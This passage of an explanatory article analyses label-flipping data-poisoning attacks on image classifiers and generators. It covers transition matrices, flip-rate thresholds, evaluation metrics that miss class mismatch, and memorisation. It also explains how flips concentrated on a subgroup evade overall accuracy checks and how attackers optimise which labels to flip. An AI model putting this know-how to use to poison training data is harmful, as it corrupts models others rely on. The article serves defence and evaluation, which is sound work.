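# Label flipping attacks on training data and their effects on image classifiers and image generators

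## What a label flip is and how an image generator can get a class wrong

A label flipping attack corrupts a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker changes the labels on some training examples, say from "dog" to "cat", but leaves the images unchanged. The model learns from images paired with labels, so wrong labels alone can teach it wrong associations, even though every image still looks ordinary.

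Suppose a dataset holds 3,000 photographs, 1,000 each of cats, dogs and horses, and someone relabels 200 of the dogs as "cat". A classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a label. If it is trained on this dataset, one in five of its dog pictures will be labelled "cat", which makes it somewhat more likely to give new dogs that label too. An image generator does the reverse, taking a label and returning a picture. If it is trained on the same dataset, it learns "cat" only from the 1,200 pictures with that label, 200 of which show dogs. If it reproduces its data faithfully, about one in six requests for a cat will produce a picture of a dog, possibly a realistic one.

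### Flips, rates and the transition matrix

A label flip changes a training example's label from the correct one to a wrong one and leaves the example itself unchanged. The source class is the true class of the relabelled images (dog, above), and the target class is the wrong label they receive (cat). A generator trained on these labels produces wrong images when asked for cats, the target class, but still produces dogs when asked for dogs.

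The flip rate is the share of labels changed, and it is hard to interpret unless the denominator is stated. In the example, the flipped labels make up 20% of the source class but only 6.7% of the whole training set.

Experiments mostly use two patterns of label flips: symmetric flips, which change a label to any other class at random, and asymmetric flips, which change it from one class to a fixed, usually similar, class. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies both to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In its asymmetric version, truck labels change to "automobile", bird labels to "airplane" and deer labels to "horse", and cat and dog labels are swapped. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) uses the same two patterns. Only five of the ten classes lose labels in the asymmetric version, and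 the rate applies only to those classes, so "40% asymmetric" changes 20% of all labels in the dataset, while "40% symmetric" changes 40%.

A transition matrix records the whole pattern. Each row is a true class, and each entry gives the probability that its images carry the label at the head of the column:

| True class | labelled "cat" | labelled "dog" | labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
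| dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A 20% symmetric pattern would instead put 0.8 down the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else.

The rows answer the classifier's problem: given a picture of a dog, which label goes with it? A generator has the opposite problem: given the label "cat", which animal goes with it? For that one needs the reverse matrix, which gives the probability of each true class for a given label. Bayes' theorem converts one matrix into the other if the class sizes are known. Here the reverse row for "cat" is 0.83 cat, 0.17 dog and 0 horse. Na and colleagues show that the pictures an ordinary generator learns to produce for a label follow a mixture with exactly these weights:

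$$p(x \mid \text{"cat"}) = \tfrac{5}{6}\,p(x \mid \text{cat}) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,p(x \mid \text{dog})$$

The share of images with the target label that belong to the source class, one sixth here, is the mixture weight β. It is easy to confuse with the flip rate, but the two can differ widely. If the dataset had held 10,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, relabeling 20% of the dogs as cats would have put 2,000 dogs and 1,000 cats under the cat label, and β would be two thirds.

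The two kinds of model also differ in how they produce their output. A classifier normally returns only its top label. One that had learned the table exactly would give a dog picture 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat" and answer "dog" every time, so the flips would cause no errors. A generator samples from what it has learned, so if it had learned the table exactly, one sixth of the pictures it made for "cat" would show dogs.

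### Attacks, honest mistakes and altered images

Many labels are wrong even when no one has attacked the dataset. Na and colleagues cite a figure of only 61.54% for the share of correct labels in Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing pictures that researchers collected from websites. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) uses one matrix to describe both the errors introduced by a deliberate adversary and the mistakes of crowdsourced workers.

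The matrix treats every image of a class as equally likely to be flipped, but an attacker can choose both the class pair and which images within the class to relabel. Thekumparampil and colleagues also point out that past records may reveal the matrix for a crowd of honest workers, whereas a defender may have no information about an adversary's. Their experiments and those of Na and colleagues both corrupt labels at random, so they measure the effects of honest error at least as directly as those of an attack.

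In clean-label poisoning, the label looks correct, but the attacker has subtly altered the image so that a model extracts the wrong features from it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by whether they change only labels, only inputs, or both, and groups fabricated examples with the last kind. Nightshade, which alters the pixels of pictures and leaves a matching caption in place, is a clean-label attack, although people often describe it as label flipping. Dirty-label poisoning covers any poisoned example whose label or caption visibly fails to match its image, and label flipping is the case in which the image is untouched.

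### Who can change a label, and what for

To flip labels, an attacker needs access to only the labels or captions, not the images. Paid annotators have this access, as does anyone who controls a model that labels data for others, such as a captioner (a vision-language model that writes captions for training text-to-image models). The author of a web page also has it, because a company that scrapes the page may use a picture and the text beside it as a training pair. Zhao and colleagues list web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors among the points where poisoned data enter.

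Federated learning also gives this access to the many participants who train copies of a shared model on data they keep private. A central server averages their copies into the next version. The server never receives the labels, so it cannot check whether a participant has flipped its own.

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies this last setting. The attacker knows the model's architecture, its training objective and the list of labels, but nothing about anyone else's data. The attacker can also weight its relabelled examples more heavily in its own training, which raises β without flipping more labels.

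Attackers' aims fall into three groups. General damage is the crudest: the attacker wants the model to be worse at everything. Even an attack that the victim notices can succeed in this sense, because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, by the time the test errors look wrong the victim has already paid for the training run. Confusion of one class with another is narrower. The attacker wants dogs to come out as cats, or the reverse, and wants everything else to work so that nobody looks closely. (The survey's word for narrow attacks is "targeted", and it applies the word to attacks on single images or on subgroups as well as on classes.)

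A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Most backdoor attacks go beyond label flipping by adding the trigger to training images, but an attacker can also create a backdoor by changing only the labels. Researchers usually measure narrow attacks and backdoors by attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The definitions of a case and of success vary between studies.

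### What each kind of model does with the label

During training, a classifier predicts a class for each example. The training procedure compares the prediction with the example's label and adjusts the model's weights to bring the two closer. If the label has been flipped, this adjustment moves the prediction toward the wrong class.

In a class-conditional generator, which produces an image of a class named in its input, the label is part of the question. The older design is the conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a label into a picture. The discriminator receives a picture together with a label and estimates whether the pair came from the training data or from the generator. Designers have fed the label to the discriminator in several ways, by appending it to the picture's features, by adding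 a classifier alongside, or through what the literature calls a projection discriminator, which computes

$$D(x,y) = h(x)^{\top} e(y) + b(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of numbers describing the picture, and $e(y)$ is a list of the same length that the network learns for the label. The term $b(x)$ scores the picture on its own, and the product scores how well the picture fits the label. Flipped labels affect the product. When real training pairs include dogs marked "cat", the discriminator learns to accept such pairs, so training does not discourage the generator from making them. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows sample images from an ordinary conditional GAN that was trained on noisy labels and fails to keep the classes apart. Thekumparampil and colleagues add that noisy labels also make the pictures themselves worse.

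A diffusion model learns, without a discriminator, to remove random noise added to training pictures, using each picture's label as an input. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the label the user has chosen. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", the model is trained to turn noise into a dog when given the label "cat". Some diffusion models train on pictures alone, and a separate classifier guides them during generation. Na and colleagues note that flipped labels leave these diffusion models intact and do their harm through the classifier.

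A text-to-image model is usually a diffusion model that uses a caption instead of a class label. A language component turns the caption into numbers, which guide the network as it removes noise. Captions don't come from a fixed list of classes, and a caption can be wrong in one word and right in the rest. If a picture of a dog asleep on a red sofa is captioned "A cat asleep on a red sofa", the caption mislabels the animal but still teaches the model correctly about the sofa. A transition matrix can still describe swaps between a few chosen nouns, but not other caption errors.

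### Three meanings of "misclassification"

Misclassification has one obvious meaning for a classifier but at least three for an image generator, and a generator can fail in one sense while passing in another.

The simplest error is class mismatch, in which the generator draws an image of a class other than the one requested, such as a dog when asked for a cat. If the model has learned its training data exactly, this happens with frequency β.

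A generator can also be used as a classifier. For a given picture, one computes the picture's probability under each label, then uses Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, to find the most probable label. This can give wrong answers, but it doesn't have to, even when the generator suffers from class mismatch. For example, the model from the opening example gives a dog photograph one sixth of the probability under "cat" that it gives under "dog". Weighted by how common the two labels are (1,200 and 800 pictures), that comes to 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", which is the dog row of the transition matrix. The classification is right every time, even though the same model draws a dog for one in six cats. It would be wrong only if more than half of the dogs carried the wrong label. For most modern generators these probabilities can't be computed directly, as Ravuri and Vinyals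 (2019) explain in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, so they train a separate classifier on the generator's pictures instead.

A label flip can also occur when someone trains a classifier on a generator's output. Each picture is labeled with the class that was requested, so any picture that shows a different class is mislabeled in the new dataset. The person training the classifier may never have used the original photographs. This used to be a minor concern because synthetic pictures made poor training data. In Ravuri and Vinyals's tests on ImageNet, a thousand-class photograph collection, a classifier trained on real pictures reached 73.09% accuracy, while one trained only on the output of BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time, reached 42.65%. Four years later, *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reported 69.24%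 from purely synthetic pictures, which is high enough to give people good reason to use them.

### Which measures register a mismatch

The most common score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes real and generated pictures through an existing image-recognition network, summarises each set of resulting features by a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and measures how far apart the two summaries are (hats mark the generated set; lower is better):

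$$d^2 = \lVert \mu - \hat{\mu} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2(\Sigma\hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID formula doesn't use labels. A generator that drew a dog for every cat and a cat for every dog would get the same FID as a perfect one, provided users requested both equally often. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* by swapping the conditions attached to 30% of 10,000 simple shapes. FID stayed constant because the pictures had not changed. The swapped conditions were size, orientation and position, but the same argument applies to class.

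Class-wise FID computes the distance separately for each class, comparing pictures requested as "cat" with real cats, and averages the results. Classification accuracy score, or CAS, is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on the generator's labelled output, so it measures the third kind of misclassification directly. Both take the label into account. Na and colleagues report all three for an ordinary diffusion model on CIFAR-10:

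| Measure | Clean labels | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.23 |
| Class-wise FID (lower is better) | 10.23 | 16.21 | 30.45 | 15.18 |
| CAS, % (higher is better) | 77.74 | 66.80 | 47.21 | 68.98 |

With 40% symmetric flips, FID barely changes, while class-wise FID triples and CAS falls by 30 points. FID also orders the datasets incorrectly, because it is worst for the asymmetric dataset out of the four. By the other two measures, that dataset is close to the 20% symmetric one, which has the same overall share of flipped labels. The small rise in FID probably comes from the flips going only one way. Requests for automobiles produce some trucks, but requests for trucks don't produce automobiles to compensate, so the pool contains too many trucks.

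Neither of the label-aware measures isolates mismatch. Class-wise FID also rises when pictures are of poor quality, and because it is an average, it dilutes an attack on a single class. In one of Shah and Ghosh's CIFAR-10 experiments, 5 malicious participants out of 50 in federated training labelled cats "dog" and gave those pictures fivefold weight. The FID of the "dog" class rose from 58.4 to 84.1, while pooled FID rose only from 52.6 to 52.9. If no other class changed, the class-wise average would rise by about 2.6 points over ten classes and by 0.03 over a thousand. Even when all 50 participants were malicious, pooled FID reached only 56.0, compared with 149.2 for the target class. A narrow attack is therefore easier to detect by checking the FID of each class separately.

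CAS can miss mismatched pictures for a different reason. Ravuri and Vinyals note that a classifier still scores 100% if it gives the correct class a probability of just 0.51 every time, so in principle a minority of mismatched pictures need not lower the score. Yet CAS fell by 30 points under the 40% symmetric flips in the table, even though each class's correct label still outnumbered any single wrong one by more than ten to one. Poorer pictures may explain some of the drop, but pooled FID hardly changed, which suggests that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of real classifiers much more than that of an ideal one that follows the majority label.

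Class-wise FID is mostly unavailable for text-to-image models because free-form captions do not divide into classes. The alternative is to run a trusted classifier on the generated images and count how many show what the user requested. This measures class mismatch directly, but DeVries and colleagues point out that it requires a classifier that already covers the same concepts, which may not exist.

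## How flipped labels change what a classifier learns

Training fits a classifier to the mix of labels that similar pictures carry. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, makes this precise. The classifier outputs a probability $q_j$ for every label $j$, and its penalty on a training example is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to that example's label. Take a group of pictures that the classifier cannot tell apart, so that it has to give all of them the same probabilities, and let $s_j$ be the share of the group with label $j$. The average penalty over the group is

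$$L(q) = -\sum_j s_j \log q_j$$

This is lowest when $q_j = s_j$ for every label, because any other choice adds the positive amount $\sum_j s_j \log(s_j/q_j)$. The dogs in the opening example therefore get 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat".

When flips depend only on an image's class, these shares come from the transition matrix $T$. If $p(i \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ truly belongs to class $i$, then

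$$s_j(x) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\, T_{ij}$$

For a picture that is clearly a dog, the sum reduces to the dog row of the matrix. Only the top label counts, so the classifier still labels such a picture correctly until flips give some wrong label a larger entry in that row than the correct label has.

### The 90% and 50% thresholds

Suppose symmetric flips change a share $r$ of the labels in each of $K$ classes. The correct label keeps $1-r$, and the other $K-1$ labels divide $r$ evenly between them. The correct label therefore stays in front as long as

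$$1 - r > \frac{r}{K-1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if flips are spread evenly across the wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of a class is flipped. Asymmetric flips give every flipped example in the source class the same wrong label. If $r$ is the fraction flipped, the correct label remains the most common only while $1-r > r$, so the classifier learns the wrong label once flips pass 50% of the source class, however many classes there are. In a balanced ten-class dataset, half of one class is only 5% of all the labels.

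| Share of the source class flipped | Correct label keeps | Each of nine wrong labels (symmetric) | The one wrong label (asymmetric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Ambiguous pictures are easier to tip, but only with asymmetric flips. Take a blurry animal that is a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4. If 20% of dogs carry the label "cat", the fitted probabilities become 0.48 for "dog" and 0.52 for "cat", and the answer changes at a flip rate far below 50%. With two candidate classes, one-way flips reverse every picture whose probability of belonging to the source class lies between 0.5 and $1/(2(1-r))$. Symmetric flips turn each $p_j$ into

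$$s_j = \frac{r}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right) p_j$$

which rises with $p_j$ for any $r$ below the threshold, so the order of the classes stays the same for every picture, blurry or not.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a network's estimated probabilities converge on the true ones as data accumulate, it reaches the best possible accuracy without countermeasures under any symmetric flip rate below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to work out how much data is needed at a given flip rate.

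Experiments had already come close to the limit. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About ten of those 100 random labels are right by luck, so 90 labels in every 101 are wrong, a flip rate of 89%. A convolutional network, then the standard design for images, still reached 91% accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean examples when there were 10 random labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. This need for clean data matters for attacks because each flip destroys a correct label, whereas Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels and kept all the correct ones. They found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones.

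When the wrong labels were skewed toward particular classes, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) tested two kinds of label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Flipping labels from each class to one other class did little harm until the share of flipped labels approached 50%. Beyond that point, the network learned the wrong labels and ignored the correct ones. Relabelling images uniformly at random caused a noticeable drop in accuracy only when the share relabelled was near 90%.

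Many published flip rates overstate how many labels change, because the experiments pick images at random and give each a label drawn from all $K$ classes, including the correct one. As *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, a stated rate of $p$ then changes only $p - p/K$ of the labels. With ten classes, a stated 90% is really 81%, and a stated 100% is 90%, exactly at the threshold. At a stated 100%, a network can only guess, and its test accuracy is about 10%. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, instead replaced every MNIST label with an incorrect one, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%. This is far worse than guessing, as the formula for $s_j$ predicts, because above the threshold the network learns to rank the true class as the least probable answer.

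### Small flip rates and local majorities

So far the flips have been spread evenly across a class. But the derivation was about groups of images that the classifier can't tell apart, and a class contains many such groups.

Suppose a class of 5,000 dog images includes 100 of black poodles photographed from the front, and an attacker changes 60 of those 100 labels to "cat". This flips 1.2% of the dog class and, if there are ten classes of the same size, 0.12% of the training set. If the classifier can distinguish front-facing black poodles from other dogs but not from each other, it fits their labels best by giving each a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", so it classifies all of them as cats. The 4,900 correct labels on other dogs don't prevent this because those pictures look different. If the 60 flips had been spread at random over the whole class, only one or two would have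 fallen on the poodles.

The wrong labels also have to be concentrated in one class to change the classifier's prediction. If the 60 flips had been spread evenly across the nine other classes, each class would have received six or seven, against 40 for "dog", and the classifier would still have labeled the poodles as dogs.

Drory and colleagues tested this on real networks. They sorted the images of each class into clusters of similar ones, then gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of MNIST's labels flipped this way, accuracy fell to about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when the same number of flips were spread at random. The network misclassified roughly the clusters that had been mislabelled and still classified the rest correctly. They attribute this to convolutional networks behaving much like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the most similar training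 examples and choose the most common label among them. The probabilities their networks gave for test images matched the label shares among nearby training images fairly closely.

Attacks can exploit this by targeting a kind of picture instead of a whole class. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) selects a subgroup, adds examples of it that all carry the same wrong label, and relies on the subgroup being distinct to keep the damage from spreading. *Fragile Giants* (2024) restricts the attacker to flipping existing labels and defines the goal as low accuracy on the subgroup with unchanged predictions elsewhere. By the arithmetic above, relabelling requires fewer mislabelled examples than adding new ones. Adding 60 mislabelled poodles to 100 correct ones leaves "dog" as the majority label, while relabelling 60 of the 100 does not.

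Random flips can also produce a local majority when the group is small. Suppose 40% of dog pictures are relabeled "cat" at random. In a group of 101 similar dogs, the chance that most are labeled "cat" is about 2%. In a group of 11 it is about 25%, and in a group of one it is 40%. With a finite dataset, accuracy therefore starts to fall before the flip rate reaches the threshold, and how soon depends on how finely the classifier divides up its training pictures.

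### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

A large network can divide its training pictures into very small groups. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and training took only a little longer than usual. On ImageNet, with a million random labels, a network reproduced 95.2% of them. The labels had no relation to the pictures, so the network must have memorised them one by one. A network that does this puts each training picture in its own group, and it learns the wrong label for a mislabelled picture because the group contains no other label.

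Zhang and colleagues also flipped only part of the labels and found that test error rose steadily with the flip rate, without the long flat stretch before 90% that the threshold predicts. Drory and colleagues saw that flat stretch because they stopped training early to avoid memorisation, using a validation set (pictures held out from training) to choose when to stop. The thresholds therefore predict error fairly well for a network stopped in time, but poorly for one trained until it reproduces every label.

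Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, showed the two stages within a single training run. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on the training set and on clean validation images. Validation accuracy peaked while the network's predictions still differed from many of the training labels, then fell as training accuracy rose. The network had learned the features that images in each class share before it memorised the wrong labels.

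One plausible reason networks fit correct labels before wrong ones is that each update averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Correctly labelled dogs produce similar adjustments, which add up, while randomly mislabelled ones produce conflicting adjustments that, as Rolnick and colleagues argue, roughly cancel out. Once the network fits the correctly labelled pictures, their penalties shrink toward zero. The wrong labels then account for most of the remaining penalty, so further training fits them.

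Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved a version of this for a small convolutional network with two classes. Each input in their model has one patch that depends on its true class and one patch of random detail. In the first stage of training, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the flipped ones to their true classes. In the second stage, it uses the random patches to memorise a fixed fraction of the flipped labels, and test error becomes at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, test error is at least 10%. The proof assumes that flip rates are below 50% and that test inputs reuse random patches from the training set, with some extra noise. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, because memorised details can cause errors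 on a new picture only if they appear in it.

More recent experiments measure memorisation directly. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a plain fully connected network on MNIST and calculated how much its predictions reveal about a picture's given label beyond what the true class reveals. On the training set, this quantity rose as the network reproduced more of the wrong labels. On held-out pictures with freshly drawn wrong labels, it stayed near zero because random flips contain no pattern that carries over to new pictures. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that ResNet18, a common convolutional network, approached 100% accuracy on the given CIFAR-10 training labels, including the wrong ones, at every symmetric flip rate tested, while its accuracy on clean test pictures fell as the rate rose.

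In these results, memorisation and poor accuracy occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests the link more directly by training an image model on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels and adding a penalty that discourages memorisation. At the penalty strength that gave the highest test accuracy, the model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than without the penalty, and about as many of the correct ones. So at least part of the harm comes from memorising and can be avoided.

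The patterns-first order has exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trains networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) and finds that they fit the wrong answers before the right ones. Every update in these experiments used the whole dataset, and the proposed explanation is that wrong labels can then produce a stronger training signal per example than correct ones. Modular arithmetic may also lack easy shared patterns like the visual features dogs have in common, though this is a guess at why the order changed. The usual order has held up well for photographs.

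Memorising wrong labels doesn't erase what the network learned before. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) applies a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the activity of such networks' inner layers and recovers much better predictions than the networks' own output. Editing the last layer's weights is enough to transfer that improvement to the network itself. Much of the damage therefore seems to lie in how the network turns its features into an answer.

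All of this concerns scattered flips. Flips concentrated on one kind of picture and sent to one label are themselves a common pattern, so a network should learn them in the first stage of training. The results of Drory and colleagues support this, since concentrated flips lowered accuracy by 20 points even when training was stopped early.

### Twenty per cent flips in three simple classifiers

Different kinds of classifier respond very differently to the same label flips. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared three older methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They changed 5%, 10% or 20% of all labels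 in a training set of 8,000 pictures to a random wrong class, trained each method on the result, and tested it on 2,000 clean pictures.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy, % | Points lost at 5% flips | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
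| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At 20% symmetric flips, the correct label still outnumbers each wrong one by 36 to 1, so the threshold implies no loss of accuracy. The random forest roughly fits that prediction, but logistic regression loses seven points on MNIST. Logistic regression isn't a large model, but it has 7,850 adjustable weights, nearly as many as there are training pictures, which leaves it room to fit individual wrong labels. A single decision tree memorises wrong labels readily, but each tree in a forest normally trains on a different random sample of the data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes and the vote cancels most of them. These are the standard explanations for the two methods, and Khan and Abusaqer don't test them.

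The small differences in the table are weak evidence. The study used one random seed, and on 2,000 test pictures an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Noise is probably why the SVM on Fashion-MNIST scored better at 20% flips than at 10%, and the forest better at 20% than at 5%. The gap between the forest and logistic regression on MNIST is too large for noise to explain.

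Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping shows up in ordinary accuracy scores, unlike the backdoors they also tested. This holds for flips spread at random over all classes, the only kind they used.

### Forty-eight truck labels

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports that flipping a tiny fraction of the training labels made a classifier fail on almost all examples of one class without changing its overall accuracy. The classifier, a convolutional network, sorts recordings of traffic at junctions in Melbourne into six kinds of vehicle. It receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time, so the task is close to image classification. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". The model then classified an average of 95.7% of the clean truck recordings in the test set as cars over three runs, a share called the attack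 success rate. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

The 48 flips are 0.5% of the dataset's roughly 9,600 recordings. But only about 260 recordings are trucks, and about 182 of those are in the training set, so the attack flipped 26% of the source class used for training. That makes the result less surprising, but one-way flips should not reverse the answer until they reach 50%, and nearly three quarters of the labels on unmistakable trucks were still correct.

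Class imbalance could explain some of the gap. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, and if some of them sound like trucks, they make the model more likely to label trucks as cars. By the earlier formula, flipping 26% of the truck labels (48 of 182) to "car" changes the prediction for every recording to which a clean model would give a truck probability between 0.50 and 0.68. Almost all test trucks would have to fall in that range to explain the reported result, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Dahme suggests that the class was too small for the model to learn a coherent representation of trucks once a quarter of its labels were flipped. But the remaining 134 correctly labelled trucks are not much fewer than the 182 from which the clean model supposedly learned.

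The attack success rate counts every truck that the poisoned model calls a car, including any that it would have called a car without the poisoning. Dahme gives the clean model's rate as "≈0%", without the confidence interval that accompanies the other figures, and this is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of a class that makes up 2.7% of the data should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't fall. Perhaps the clean model was already calling most trucks cars, or confusing them with something else such as buses, or perhaps the other classes happened to improve by just enough to make up the difference. The clean model's 87.6% accuracy is only about three points higher than it would get by answering "car" every time, so it can't have been very good at recognising rare vehicles in general.

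Two other results suggest the same thing. Flipping 96 labels, more than half of the training trucks, gave an attack success rate of 94.9%, and 192 flips gave 95.7%, so crossing the 50% threshold made no difference. (There were only about 182 trucks available to flip, fewer than 192, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.) In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a small white square on the spectrograms of the 48 relabelled trucks. Every truck without the square then had a correct label, so a model that used the square to identify the relabelled trucks should have classified the others as trucks. It still classified 94.9% of trucks without the square as cars. Dahme takes this to mean that the trigger is redundant in small classes, but the result would also be expected if the model had never learned to recognise trucks.

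The clean model's accuracy on trucks alone would settle the question. Until someone reports it, the study is weak evidence that 48 flips can disable a class, though it does show how poorly overall accuracy would reveal it. Overall accuracy is an average of the classes' accuracies $a_c$, weighted by each class's share $\pi_c$ of the test data:

$$A = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

If an attack reduces accuracy only on trucks, even a complete failure to recognise them can't lower $A$ by more than 2.7 points. Flips that also damage other classes can lower it further, so Dahme goes too far in stating that this limit holds for any attack method. The same failure on one class would lower accuracy by up to 10 points in a balanced ten-class test and by up to 0.1 points in a balanced test with a thousand classes. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal the failure in all three tests.

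A flip rate is therefore a poor guide to damage unless one also knows where the flips fell. For example, 250 flips in a balanced training set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes is a rate of 0.5%, the same as Dahme reports. If the flips are scattered at random, about 99.5% of the labels in every sizeable group of similar pictures remain correct, and the flips should have little effect on a network that stops training early. If they all relabel pictures from one class as another, they affect 5% of the source class and change the model's predictions only for pictures it already rated about equally likely to belong to either class. If they are concentrated on 400 pictures of one recognisable kind, they outnumber the correct labels and the model gets that kind wrong every time, yet overall accuracy falls by less than one point if the test data have the same make-up. An attacker who can choose which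 labels to flip will look for groups like this, and needs some way of finding them.

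## How attackers choose which labels to flip

The attacker's search is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Let the training set hold images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and let $y'_1,\dots,y'_n$ be the labels that the attacker hands over. The victim trains on these and arrives at weights $\theta$ that make the total penalty as low as possible. The attacker wants the labels whose resulting model makes the most errors, and can change at most $m$ of them:

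$$\max_{y'}\ \mathrm{Err}\big(\theta(y')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(y')=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y'_i\big),\qquad \big|\{i: y'_i\neq y_i\}\big|\le m$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output, $\ell$ is the penalty on one example, and Err is the error on clean test images. An attacker with a narrower goal replaces Err with another score, such as the share of dog images that the model classifies as cats.

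Attackers can find the best set of flips exactly only for tiny datasets, because the only sure way to score a set is to train a model on it, and there are far too many sets to try. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, ran an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples in two classes. There were more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a twelve-core machine. Picking flips one at a time doesn't guarantee the best set, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of every other flip. Choosing flips is a two-level problem, since the attacker's best choice depends on how the victim's model trains on the flipped labels. Even the simplest two-level problems, with linear functions at both levels, are NP-hard, so no known method solves them efficiently as they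 grow. Attackers therefore approximate, and the attacks below differ mainly in what they substitute for the victim's training run.

### Support vector machines

The earliest work on choosing which labels to flip dealt with spam filters and intrusion detectors, which sort examples into two classes and often used support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM gives each example a score $f(x)$, positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a penalty of $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$. Training balances the sum of these penalties against a term that favours a simple boundary.

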